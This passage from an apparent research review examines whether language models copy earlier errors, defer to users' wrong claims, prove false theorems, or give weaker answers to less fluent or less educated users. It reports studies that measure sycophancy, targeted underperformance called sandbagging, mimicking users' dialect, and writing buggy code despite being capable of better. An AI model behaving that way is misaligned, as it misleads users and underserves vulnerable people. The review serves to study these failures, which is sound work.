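Deleting a record can also hide damage that still needs repair. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents that had entered a wrong value in a plan, such as the wrong venue for one day of the week, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over. When a note named the mistake and gave the correct value, the new models got 66% of the next few entries right, compared with 51% when the note contained nothing useful. In another version, the researchers rewrote the history to show the agent entering the correct value, but left the wrong one in the plan. The score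 fell from 50% to 44%. If the models had simply been copying what they read, this version should have helped, since it also contained the right value. REVISE and FILTER don't have this risk, because a wrong draft solution to a mathematics problem has no effects outside the text.

A history of mistakes may even be useful if it includes the repairs. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that after agents had recovered from an error, they recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of errors of other types. The agents may have learned from the first repair, or some types of error may be easier to fix.

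Uneven difficulty also makes it hard to tell whether failed attempts harm later ones. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) estimates that an agent's error rate per step is seven times higher after a failed attempt. The estimate rests on a coding system that solved 76.1% of its tasks on the first try and 81.2% within three. If the tries were independent, three should have solved 98.6%, and Yang attributes the shortfall to failed attempts left in the context. But some tasks are harder than others, and a system that fails a hard task once is likely to fail it again. A second system in the same paper started every attempt with a fresh context and fell even further short, solving 49.5% of its tasks within five tries when independent tries should have solved 86.7%.

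Current coding agents show how much damage errors can do even when the agent can't see its earlier attempts. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents series of 20 programming requests. Each request began a new conversation but used the code the agent had left behind. On average, the agents completed 95% of requests given one at a time. At that rate, 36% of the series (0.95²⁰) should be free of failures, and 39% were. A constant error rate is therefore enough to explain how many series had no failures.

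Models failed more often when earlier requests were still failing. GPT-6 Astra completed 94% of requests when no earlier request was still failing, but 69% when at least three were. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 97% and 78%, respectively. Some of this difference arises because failures are more common in difficult projects. But when Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same requests with different code, the agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often with the original developers' code than with code that contained an unnoticed mistake.

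Each conversation was new, so the agents can't have been imitating a record of their own failures. They may have copied flaws from the existing code, as in Sun and colleagues' experiments, or their new code may have failed because it relied on something broken. Working from their own code made little difference when that code had passed all the tests; the agents did only about 1 point worse than with the developers' code. Once an agent had repaired a mistake, it was no more likely to fail the next request than if it had never made the mistake.

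## Do models adopt mistakes that the user makes or suggests?

Suppose a shop's sales were 10 in every month of the year. A user asks a model for the annual total and adds, "I think it's 110." The model answers 110, although it answers 120 when the user offers no guess. It may be deferring to the user, because post-training rewarded answers that people liked, and people often like agreement. Or it may be continuing the pattern in its context, where the only total so far is 110. The two causes need different remedies, because training a model to contradict users wouldn't stop it from copying a wrong total out of an old report.

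Researchers can separate the causes by keeping the error the same and changing who makes it. The 110 could come from the user, from the assistant's earlier reply, or from a colleague whom the user quotes. A model that defers should follow the error most often when it comes from the user. A model that continues patterns should follow it no more often when it comes from the user than from anyone else, but more often when it is repeated. Author inference also predicts that the assistant's earlier replies have the most influence, because they are the best evidence of how the assistant writes.

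### Poems with the wrong poet's name

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. They chose 15 famous poems and checked that every assistant could name each poet. They then wrote 300 prompts that named the wrong poet and asked for an analysis of the poem. One attributed John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath. They counted an answer as repeating the mistake if it contained the wrong poet's name and not the right one.

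The assistants frequently repeated the mistake, although they could name the correct poets. The paper gives the rates only in a graph, and the scoring was crude, because an answer that denied Plath had written the poem but didn't mention Donne would also count as a repeated mistake. *When Large Language Models contradict humans?*, a follow-up from the same year, put the wrong name at the start of the request and found the same behaviour.

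Neither version of the test separates the two causes, because the wrong name comes from the user and is also the only name in the context. Another test by Sharma and colleagues doesn't separate them either. In that test, the user suggested a wrong answer but said they were very unsure. This lowered accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop for Llama 2.

In a third test, the assistants had no mistake to copy. After they answered correctly, the user wrote, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The assistants often apologised, and some of them replaced the correct answer with a wrong one. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. This looks more like deference, although a model that only predicts text might also apologise, since people usually ask "Are you sure?" when they suspect a mistake.

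### Does human feedback reward agreement?

To find out where deference might come from, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people chose the more helpful of two answers. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a formula that predicts people's choices:

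P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight of that feature, and σ turns the weighted sum into a probability. Agreement with the user was consistently one of the best predictors of people's choices. But people were also more likely to choose truthful answers, and no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6%.

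People may have preferred answers that agreed with the user simply because the user was often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) checked this by grading both the answers and the users' claims in three datasets. The table shows how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the rejected answer did, minus how often it agreed less.

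| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

In two of the datasets, people rewarded agreement mainly when the user was right. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where the gap was largest on moral claims that the grader judged invalid. People there vote on answers to their own questions, so some may have rewarded answers that took their side in a dispute. A model could also learn to agree too much from data in which users are mostly right, because agreeing would earn more reward on average.

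Training without preference votes may also make models defer to users. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* reports that Flan-PaLM 8B, which was trained on tasks phrased as instructions, repeated the user's opinion 26% more often than its base model, PaLM 8B. Yet the same kind of training made PaLM models less likely to follow flipped labels. If deference and pattern continuation had a single cause, we would expect training to move both in the same direction. The comparison is loose, though, because flipped labels mostly affected models much larger than 8B.

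### The same mistake from the user and from the assistant

Nam and colleagues compared errors from the user with errors from the assistant in GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used 43 problems about the positions and intersections of shapes, all with numerical answers. For each problem, they inserted a wrong answer that either the user suggested or the assistant appeared to have already given. This was the model's most common wrong answer, or a random whole number up to 100 if the model never got the problem wrong.

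Accuracy fell by an average of 39% after the user's error and 37% after the assistant's. With only 43 problems, a two-point difference means little. Deference alone can't explain why accuracy fell so much after the assistant's error, because the user hadn't endorsed that answer and had only asked the question again, which might suggest that the answer was unsatisfactory.

In programming, accuracy fell by 45% after one wrong suggestion from the user and by 36% after five wrong replies from the assistant. Deference to the user may partly explain this, since one user error did more harm than five assistant errors. But Nam and colleagues chose 50 problems that each model had already failed once. The scores therefore show that planted errors make it harder to succeed on another try, but they are weaker evidence about whether models lose the ability to solve problems they normally get right.

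The clearest evidence that deference to the user is not the only cause comes from a study of opinions. Nam and colleagues asked each model 50 times whether it agreed with each of 56 controversial claims, such as that employers should be allowed to monitor their employees, to find its usual position. Without further context, fewer than 5% of answers went against that position. The share rose to 18% when the user supported the opposite view, and to 28% when the assistant appeared to have expressed that view earlier.

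If the main cause were a tendency to please the user, the order should be reversed. Author inference fits better, because an assistant that has just said yes will probably say yes again, while a user's opinion is weaker evidence of what the assistant will say. Developers may also have trained these models not to take the user's side on controversial subjects, which would lower the 18% and make it weak evidence about factual questions. The user's view still has an effect, since 18% is well above 5%, but either author inference or a tendency to please could produce it.

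Repeating an error lowered accuracy further. In three small open-weight models tested on six sets of multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell by 10% to 42% after one wrong reply from the assistant and by 24% to 62% after five. The user's wishes hadn't changed, so the larger drop suggests that the models were continuing a pattern. When the models got a science question wrong, they also became more likely to choose the planted answer, as the table shows for four of the seven models in that test. By chance, about 33% of wrong answers would match the planted one.

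| Model | Assistant gave it twice | Assistant gave it five times | User suggested it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 70% | 90% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 72% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 58% | 65% | 89% |
| Qwen3 4B | 87% | 90% | 47% |

Qwen2.5 3B copied the user much more than the assistant, while Qwen3 4B did the opposite, so the balance between the two causes seems to differ even among models from the same company. These percentages cover only wrong answers, so they don't show how often the models were wrong. Further training on conversations with planted errors made small models more resistant to both kinds of error.

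### The same mistake from a third party

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, added the missing comparison with third parties and used newer models (Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra). They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence supporting a plausible wrong option. The sentence attributed this option to the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook or several independent sources. In another version, a lookup tool gave the model the wrong answer.

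The models followed the user more often than the friend, but they followed professors, textbooks and tools far more often than the user. When the user and a professor supported different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually switched to the professor's. They also followed a source more often when the prompt described it as right 90% of the time rather than 50% or 20%.

Simple copying doesn't predict these differences, because the prompts supported the same wrong option in much the same way. Shapira and colleagues propose a third explanation, that models treat claims in their context as evidence and give too much weight to a user's unsupported guess. In the sales example, a model that can add shouldn't change its answer just because the user thinks the total is 110, though it might reasonably do so if the user said the accountant had found 10 in refunds.

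They also tested whether the models were seeking approval. In some prompts, they told the model that the user would see its answer, and in others that only a private grader would. In both cases, they said that the score depended only on accuracy. The user's wrong claim had about the same effect either way, and separate checks showed that the models understood who would see the answer. This is evidence that the models weren't agreeing to please whoever would see the answer. They could still have learned from human feedback to agree with the user regardless of who sees the answer.

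Models that resist users' suggestions can also resist good advice. In another test, where half of the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a trustworthy source, they adopted it 27% and 98% of the time. Telling models not to defer to the user also made them less willing to follow reliable sources, which the instructions didn't mention.

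The prompts in these tests asked only for the letter of the answer, so models may defer less when they can work through the problem first. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning made models less likely to follow misleading suggestions, especially when their original answer was correct.

To look for a shared mechanism, Shapira and colleagues removed some of the weights that supported deference in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They estimated the effect of setting each weight w to zero as

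change in loss ≈ −w × ∂ℓ/∂w

where ℓ is the negative log probability of a deferential answer. A large positive value means that the model would become less likely to give that answer without the weight. After excluding weights that were important for ordinary answers, they set the 1,000 highest-scoring ones to zero, out of billions.

The models then deferred less to users, including on new questions and with new wordings. They also accepted fewer corrections from experts, textbooks and tools, but they still learned arbitrary labels from few-shot demonstrations about as well as before. So in these two models, deferring to users seems to rely partly on the same mechanisms as using evidence, and much less on those for learning label patterns. The result would be stronger if the label test had included wrong labels, since it measured only whether the models could learn from consistent examples.

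If models treat a user's claim as evidence, a good-looking argument should make the claim more persuasive. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compared three ways of suggesting a wrong answer to a probability problem. The user gave only a number, added a deliberately faulty explanation, or supplied a wrong solution written by another model. The model-written solution was by far the most disruptive. Its final answer could also differ from the wrong number in the other two versions, so the argument may not be the only reason. Still, the result resembles Cheng and colleagues' finding that wrong drafts mislead even reasoning models.

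In tests on 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. A long analytical text slightly lowered it, but an earlier conversation raised it, even when the conversation came from a different person with different views. The models therefore can't always have been simply adopting the user's opinions. A personal conversation may make an agreeable reply more likely whoever the user is, and a profile may also affect accuracy in other ways, for instance by making the user seem less educated.

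### Proofs of false theorems

A user can also build a mistake into the request itself, for example by writing "Show that the annual total is 110" instead of asking whether 110 is right. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) tested such requests with 504 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2025. GPT-5 mini changed each problem into a plausible but false statement, and a medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad checked the results. One original problem was to find the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a hexagon. In the altered version, the model is told to show that the difference is 40, which is false.

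The table shows how often three models accepted the false version of a proof problem. GPT-5 offered a proof of the false statement 29% of the time, the lowest rate among the ten models tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 37.5% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.1 70.2%. Some of these failures may reflect a lack of mathematical ability, so Petrov and colleagues also checked whether each model could prove the original, true statement.

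| Model | Could prove the original | Could not prove the original |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.5% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.3% | 56.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 42.4% | 43.2% |

The middle column is closer to showing quality-matching, because the model could solve a nearly identical problem. All ten models still accepted at least a fifth of the false statements in that group. Most accepted many more when they couldn't prove the original. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* also found that models were easier to sway when their original answer was wrong. Nam and colleagues, however, found only a weak relation between how well small models first did on a question and how well they did after a planted error. Those models may have followed the planted answer so readily that their own knowledge made little difference.

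Petrov and colleagues also asked models to invent a theorem, replaced the reply with a false theorem from the study's collection, and then asked for a proof. As with the controversial claims, the models accepted false theorems even more often when the theorems seemed to be their own than when they came from the user, by up to 15.6%.

Pattern continuation could also explain why models accept a false theorem from the user. Textbooks and competitions seldom ask students to prove something false, so in the text that models learn from, a proof almost always follows the words "prove that". Telling models to check the statement first reduced the problem, and DeepSeek-V3.1 improved the most, by 34.1%. But much of the gain came from models that corrected the statement without saying so and proved the corrected version, which could leave the user believing the original.

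BrokenArXiv, a newer test in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), gives models false versions of results from research papers published between February and April 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 72% for resisting them, up from 38% for GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 16% and Claude Opus 4.6 less than 5%. Skill at mathematics isn't enough to keep a model from accepting false statements, since GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the 2026 USA Math Olympiad, where the task is to prove true ones.

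In a variant with 56 of these problems, the researchers asked three models to judge whether a statement was true or false. The last column is calculated from the models' accuracy on true statements.

| Model | Resisted when asked to prove a false statement | Judged a false statement false | Judged a true statement false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 60.7% | 18.7% |
| GLM 5.1 | 12.1% | 49.1% | 36.6% |
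| Step 3.5 Flash | 7.1% | 41.1% | 47.3% |

Gemini rejected false statements about three times as often as true ones, so it could often tell them apart. Yet when a request assumed that a false statement was true, it usually wrote a proof. Step 3.5 Flash rejected true statements slightly more often than false ones, so its false proofs may simply reflect a lack of ability. Giving Gemini two chances to criticise and revise its proof raised its score from 13.8% to 34.8%. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, models still failed mainly because they tried to repair the proof instead of rejecting the statement.

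## Does poor writing in the prompt lower the quality of the answer?

A prompt can be badly written even if it contains no factual mistakes. The effect of bad writing on the answer matters most to people who ask for help because they find writing hard. If models match the quality of a prompt's writing, a learner of English who asks for a job application will get a weaker one than a fluent speaker who makes the same request.

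Zhou and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with FABLE, a dataset of 190,911 English prompts. They started from real requests that people had sent to chatbots in Chinese, all for writing tasks such as summaries, emails, stories, translations and edits. A language model, Qwen3-32B, then translated the requests into English at different levels of fluency. A profile told it how good the English should be on five dimensions, each on a scale from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent):

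- **Content:** how relevant and well developed the ideas are.
- **Organisation:** whether the ideas come in a logical order.
- **Vocabulary:** how varied and apt the words are.
- **Language use:** grammar and sentence construction.
- **Mechanics:** spelling, punctuation, capital letters and layout.

Some profiles used one level throughout, while others mixed levels at random, such as rich vocabulary with poor spelling. One request asks for an email about Chinese food. At the lowest level, it begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate", and a more fluent version begins "Your foreign friend is going to introduce Chinese cuisine to classmates". Both then ask for a recommended dish and a length of about 120 words.

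Zhou and colleagues gave the same 5,000 prompts to 34 open-weight models with 0.8 billion to 70 billion weights. They counted spelling and grammar errors with a proofreading program. One language model scored the writing in prompts and responses on the five dimensions, and another scored the overall quality of each response from 1 to 5.

### Models match the content but not the spelling

Prompts with more spelling and grammar errors didn't lead to responses with noticeably more of those errors. But prompts with weaker content, organisation or vocabulary tended to get responses that were weaker in the same respects.

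The author-inference account on its own would predict copied spelling errors too, since people who misspell one sentence usually misspell the next. Post-training may explain the difference. A grader can easily spot a misspelt word and mark it down, but may not notice that a fluent answer lacks substance. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) reports a related result on word choice in conversation. The base version of Gemma 3 4B introduced fewer new words than people do, with a novelty score of 0.67 against 0.76, while the instruction-tuned version matched the human score.

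The overall quality of the responses also depended on the prompt. Each extra level on one dimension was associated with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 points out of 5, while a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. The estimates for prompts cover only four dimensions, because organisation varied too closely with the others for Zhou and colleagues to estimate its effect separately. If we add up the four effects, a prompt one level better on all four should get a response that scores roughly 0.3 to 0.5 points higher, more than the gain from the larger model.

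There are two reasons to be careful with these results. The finding that responses match the prompt's content, organisation and vocabulary comes from only three models, Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, none of which is among the 34. The analysis also did not control for the kind of request. Someone who asks for a detailed business plan will probably describe the business in detail, so both the prompt and the plan will score well on content, even if the model would have written an equally good plan from a shorter description.

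Weak content may also make the request unclear. At the lowest level, the translating model had to make the ideas vague, off-topic or too thin to evaluate. People rated 100 translations an average of 4.13 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning, and the ratings had no clear link to the content level, so most of the prompts still made much the same request. However, the model that judged overall quality received an accurate translation of the original request instead of the prompt given to the responding model. A response could therefore lose marks for omitting a detail that was not in its prompt.

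The judge's scores also agreed only moderately with human scores, with a correlation of 0.55 between the judge's scores and the average of two people's scores on 100 responses. Random scoring errors would mostly make a real effect harder to see, but a consistent bias toward certain kinds of response could create an effect that people wouldn't notice.

To compare prompts with more similar meanings, Zhou and colleagues paired Chinese requests that asked for nearly the same thing and translated them at different levels of fluency. Better content, vocabulary and mechanics still went with better responses, but organisation had almost no effect, and better grammar now went with slightly worse responses. There is no obvious reason why good grammar would do harm, so the analysis probably can't fully separate dimensions that usually improve together. The overall link between fluent prompts and better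 responses is more certain than which aspect of fluency is responsible for it.

Mechanics was among the dimensions that most affected overall quality, even though the responses didn't repeat the spelling errors, so copying can't be the whole explanation. Zhou and colleagues suggest that content and mechanics matter because they affect how clear the request is.

### Three explanations for a worse answer

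Poor writing could lower the quality of an answer in at least three ways. The model might imitate the writing, misunderstand the request, or conclude that this user needs a simpler answer. These explanations lead to different predictions about the answer and what would improve it.

| Explanation | What the worse answer should look like | What should improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | It has the same weaknesses as the prompt | A better-written prompt with the same information |
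| Misunderstanding | It answers a different request or misses part of this one | Supplying the missing or garbled information |
| Lower estimate of the user's needs | It is correct and fluent but simpler or less complete | Saying that the answer is for an expert |

Imitation and a low estimate of the user's needs both count as quality-matching if the user would have preferred the fuller answer. Misunderstanding doesn't count, because it results from an unclear request. FABLE can't show how much each explanation contributes, since its weakest prompts could cause all three.

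### Typos make the request harder to read

Tests with typos give the best evidence that models misunderstand poorly written prompts. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put typos in 10% of the words in questions about reading, common sense and mathematics. In one version, they replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, and in another they swapped two adjacent letters. In a third, they left the words intact and added fillers such as "um" and "you know".

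On school mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-9B got 84.5% right with clean prompts, 70.6% with wrong-key typos, 56.9% with swapped letters and 84.0% with filler words. Fillers make the writer sound casual or hesitant but don't obscure the question. If the model had been matching the writer's apparent ability, fillers should have noticeably lowered its score too.

Zhu and colleagues trace the damage to the way models divide text into tokens. A familiar word such as "explains" may be a single token, but "expkains" breaks into several rare fragments, which draw a large share of the model's attention. Replacing the fragments' internal representations with those of similar clean tokens raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on mathematics from 42% to 52%, compared with 80% on clean prompts. The damage was greatest in mathematics, largely because it affected numbers, which readers often can't guess from the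 rest of the sentence as they can a misspelt verb.

Newer models have this problem too. Averaged over the four tests, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5% with wrong keys. With reasoning turned on, it fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%. Spell-checking the prompts or having a model repair them didn't consistently restore accuracy. If the models had simply been imitating a careless writer, correcting the prompt should have restored it, as long as the correction recovered the intended words.

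The effect of typos varies widely between tests and models. *LANTERN* (2026) reports that typos lowered small open models' scores on MMLU, but Gemma 2 2B did slightly better with typos on a harder version of the exam. Larger models weren't consistently more resistant. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, added typos to 100 multiple-choice law questions and found that three small OpenAI models generally did worse. GPT-4.1 nano, one of the three, began several answers by pointing out a likely typo, so a model can notice a typo without disregarding it.

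People without legal training also tend to leave out facts that matter or bury them in a long story. Lou and Shin cite an experiment in which lay people and lawyers wrote claims based on the same events. The lay people reported the relevant details less effectively, and retired judges rated their claims lower. A model that reads such a claim may give worse advice because it doesn't have the facts, even if it would advise the same person well given a complete account.

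### Does the answer depend on who the user seems to be?

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues put a short biography of a "very educated" or "very uneducated" user before the same questions about common misconceptions. The models tended to give less accurate answers to the less educated users. The paper calls this sandbagging, although the trigger here is the user's apparent education rather than signs of a test. The models weren't publicly available, and the paper doesn't report their accuracy without a biography.

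*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) added that baseline and tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 817 questions about misconceptions and 1,000 science exam questions, all multiple choice. For one experiment, the researchers wrote pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and nearly the same wording, but different levels of education. The table shows the share of science questions each model answered correctly.

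| Biography before the question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, more educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| American, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

GPT-4's answers hardly changed. Llama 3 8B did much worse with any of the biographies, including that of a highly educated American, so its losses can't be due to low education alone. Claude 3 Opus is the clearest case, losing less than one point when the biography described an educated Iranian and 26 points when it described a less educated one. The questions were identical and clearly written, so misunderstanding them can't explain the difference.

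Claude lost some points by refusing to answer, and any response that didn't choose an option counted as a refusal. Across both sets of questions, it refused 10.9% of the time for less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% without a biography. The refusals suggest several causes, and some look like imitation. In these, Claude wrote in an exaggerated version of the user's voice, as in "I tink da monkey gonna learn ta interact wit da humans". After the biography of a Texan with little schooling, it seemed to imitate the user's supposed ignorance as well as the accent, writing that it had never heard of amniotic eggs.

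In other refusals, Claude wrote that a question was too technical for someone with the user's background, which fits a low estimate of what the user needs. It also refused to tell a less educated Russian user which type of bomb releases most of its energy as heat, although it answered "nuclear" when the prompt had no biography. Claude may have judged that user to be a greater risk. Poole-Dayan and colleagues describe these kinds of refusal but don't count them separately, so we can't say which was most common.

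The biographies were caricatures, and those of less educated users in the main experiment used broken English or heavy dialect. The effect may be much smaller with less extreme material. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) tried to replicate Perez and colleagues' result with six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and 750 hand-checked reasoning questions. Adding either type of biography lowered accuracy by an average of 1%, and accuracy was 0.1% higher for the less educated users than for the highly educated ones.

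The two studies tested different users and tasks, which may help explain their different results. Claude's performance dropped most for users who were both foreign and less educated, whereas Vaugrante and colleagues varied only education. They also used reasoning problems instead of questions about facts and misconceptions. A user's biography may affect a model's answer less when the model is working through a problem than when it either states a fact or withholds it.

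### What if real people write the prompts?

In *Native Design Bias* (2024), Reusens, Borchert and colleagues avoided caricatures by collecting more than 12,000 prompts from 124 native and non-native speakers of English. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet and Qwen1.5 7B. On tasks with objectively correct answers, the gap between the two groups was at most about one percentage point; GPT-4o got 94% right for native speakers and 93% for non-native speakers. On the writing tasks, non-native speakers got slightly better results overall, perhaps because they kept closer to the original wording when asked to paraphrase a sentence. But most of the non-native speakers had very good English, so the study is weak evidence about people who struggle to write it.

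Telling the model about the writer had a much larger effect in one case. When Reusens and colleagues told Claude 3 Sonnet that the writer was a non-native speaker, its accuracy on the objective tasks fell from 87% to 63%. It fell to the same level when they wrongly described native speakers as non-native, so the description caused the drop, not the writing. However, Sonnet had answered several questions in Spanish, French or Indonesian, perhaps to help the writer. An answer in the wrong language can still contain the right information, so the 24-point drop overstates how much Sonnet's knowledge or reasoning suffered.

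### Advice for patients

Small changes in wording can affect whether a model tells someone to see a doctor. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med on 208 cases from cancer patients' messages and online health questions. They altered the text without intending to change the medical facts, by adding typos or extra spaces, making the patient sound uncertain, or using more colourful, dramatic language. They also swapped the patient's gender where it had no medical relevance.

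A model may give different advice when it reads the same message twice, so the researchers subtracted the changes they saw when they repeated a message unaltered. The table shows the remaining changes, in percentage points, in advice on whether patients should manage the problem at home.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed to less care | Wrongly changed to less care |
|---|---|---|---|
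| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Uncertain wording | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Colourful wording | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |

The last column covers only the cases where the researchers had a doctor's answer to compare, so it can be higher than the column before it. Typos often changed the advice, but not clearly towards less care. Colourful wording did the most harm, although it isn't necessarily poor writing. Swapping the patient's gender changed the advice about as often as typos did. The models seem to have been sensitive to many irrelevant details, not to poor writing in particular.

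A second experiment had a similar result. When Gourabathina and colleagues had models diagnose simulated patients, typos lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on the format of the conversation. Swapping the patient's gender lowered it by 7.4 to 7.7 points.

Uncertain wording is harder to interpret. A patient who writes "I might have a fever" gives weaker evidence of a fever than one who writes "I have a fever", so a doctor might reasonably respond differently too. However, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) reports that models changed their treatment advice more than clinicians did when the style of the language changed but the medical content stayed the same.

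*MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers wrote 4,320 versions of 60 low-risk medical questions in English and Chinese. Some versions used correct medical terms and a clear structure, while others suggested that the user knew less about health. They varied formality separately, so that a user could sound casual but well informed.

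All five models gave simpler answers to users who seemed to know less. For formal questions in English, the difference ranged from 0.08 to 0.15 points on a scale from 1 to 5. These answers left out more key information and gave less practical guidance, but two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230. Casual language by itself didn't make the answers simpler.

Of the three explanations, a lower estimate of the user's needs fits this pattern best. The models answered the question and didn't imitate the user's lack of medical knowledge by making false statements. But the better-informed versions also gave clearer context, so some of the information may be missing because the other users hadn't clearly asked for it.

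Xu and colleagues also told the models to keep the medical content the same for every user and adapt only the wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score for oversimplification improved by about 8% across all users, so it could give fuller answers than it did by default. GPT-5.4 barely changed, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had oversimplified the least, got slightly worse.

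## Is quality-matching a failure of capability or of alignment?

When Xu and colleagues told models to keep the medical content constant, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave fuller answers, but GPT-5.4's answers barely changed. GPT-5.4 may have been unable to do better, or that instruction may have been the wrong way to get a better answer.

The difference affects what we should expect from stronger models. If a model continues buggy code with more buggy code because it can't do better, greater skill should solve the problem. If it can do better and doesn't, greater skill may make the problem worse, because the model will also get better at recognising careless code and continuing it in the same style. *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* argues that people who confuse the two will misjudge how dangerous a system is. Its example is a military drone that shoots a child. A drone that can't aim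 would kill only by chance, but one that aims well might have learned to shoot anyone in a hat, because the soldiers in its training data wore hats and the civilians didn't.

### The definition in the Codex paper

In 2021, researchers informally called a model "intent aligned" if it intends to do what the user wants. Chen and colleagues were unsure whether Codex had intentions at all, so they looked for conditions that an experiment could check. On their definition, a model is intent misaligned if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, and it is both:

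- capable of outputting A instead, and
- capable of telling situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

In the sales example, A is a function that adds up all twelve months and B is one that leaves out December. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a model that doesn't meet them may still be misaligned.

A model can be "capable" of a task even if it doesn't normally show the ability. Chen and colleagues accept two kinds of evidence for such a latent ability. The first is that someone can bring it out by rewording the prompt, fine-tuning on far less data than the original training used, or altering the network directly ("model surgery"), as long as the technique uses what the model already has rather than teaching it something new. The second is that the model succeeds at a different task that requires the same skill. For instance, a model that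 correctly adds three-digit numbers can presumably add single digits, so if it gets 4 + 5 wrong after a page of wrong sums, the cause isn't a lack of ability.

It can be hard to tell whether a technique reveals an ability or adds one. Further training on correct, self-contained functions raised Codex's pass rate from 28.8% to 37.7%, and it could have done either. The gain from choosing among the model's own solutions is easier to classify. Chen and colleagues had the further-trained model write 100 solutions to each problem and picked the one with the highest average log probability per token. These solutions passed 44.5% of the time. The choice used only the model's own probabilities, so the extra gain of about 7 points came from information the model already had. Choosing with the unit tests raised the pass rate to 77.5%, but the tests supplied information the model lacked.

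### From the experiment to the verdict

Chen and colleagues' argument that Codex was misaligned has four steps:

1. The user wants correct code. A comment in the prompt says so, even if the previous code has bugs.
2. Codex can write better code than it does after buggy examples, because it writes fewer bugs after good ones.
3. Codex can tell that the user wants correct code, because developers could easily fine-tune it to detect the comment.
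4. Codex nevertheless writes more bugs after buggy examples.

They assumed step 3 without testing it. The assumption is plausible, since the comment always had the same wording and slightly improved Codex's code. But the condition may be too easy to satisfy. A keyword search could detect the comment without any grasp of what the user wants, and a little fine-tuning could probably teach almost any language model to do the same. If detecting the comment is enough, the condition excludes hardly any models. A more demanding test would leave out the comment and check whether Codex could infer what the user wants from ordinary signs. For example, the task descriptions in the experiment often included sample inputs with their correct outputs, which strongly suggest that the user doesn't want buggy code.

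Step 3 needs less guesswork for current agents. When Sun and colleagues warned agents about bugs in the existing code, the gap narrowed for every agent but did not close, so the agents must have registered what the user wanted.

### Could flawed text put the better answer out of reach?

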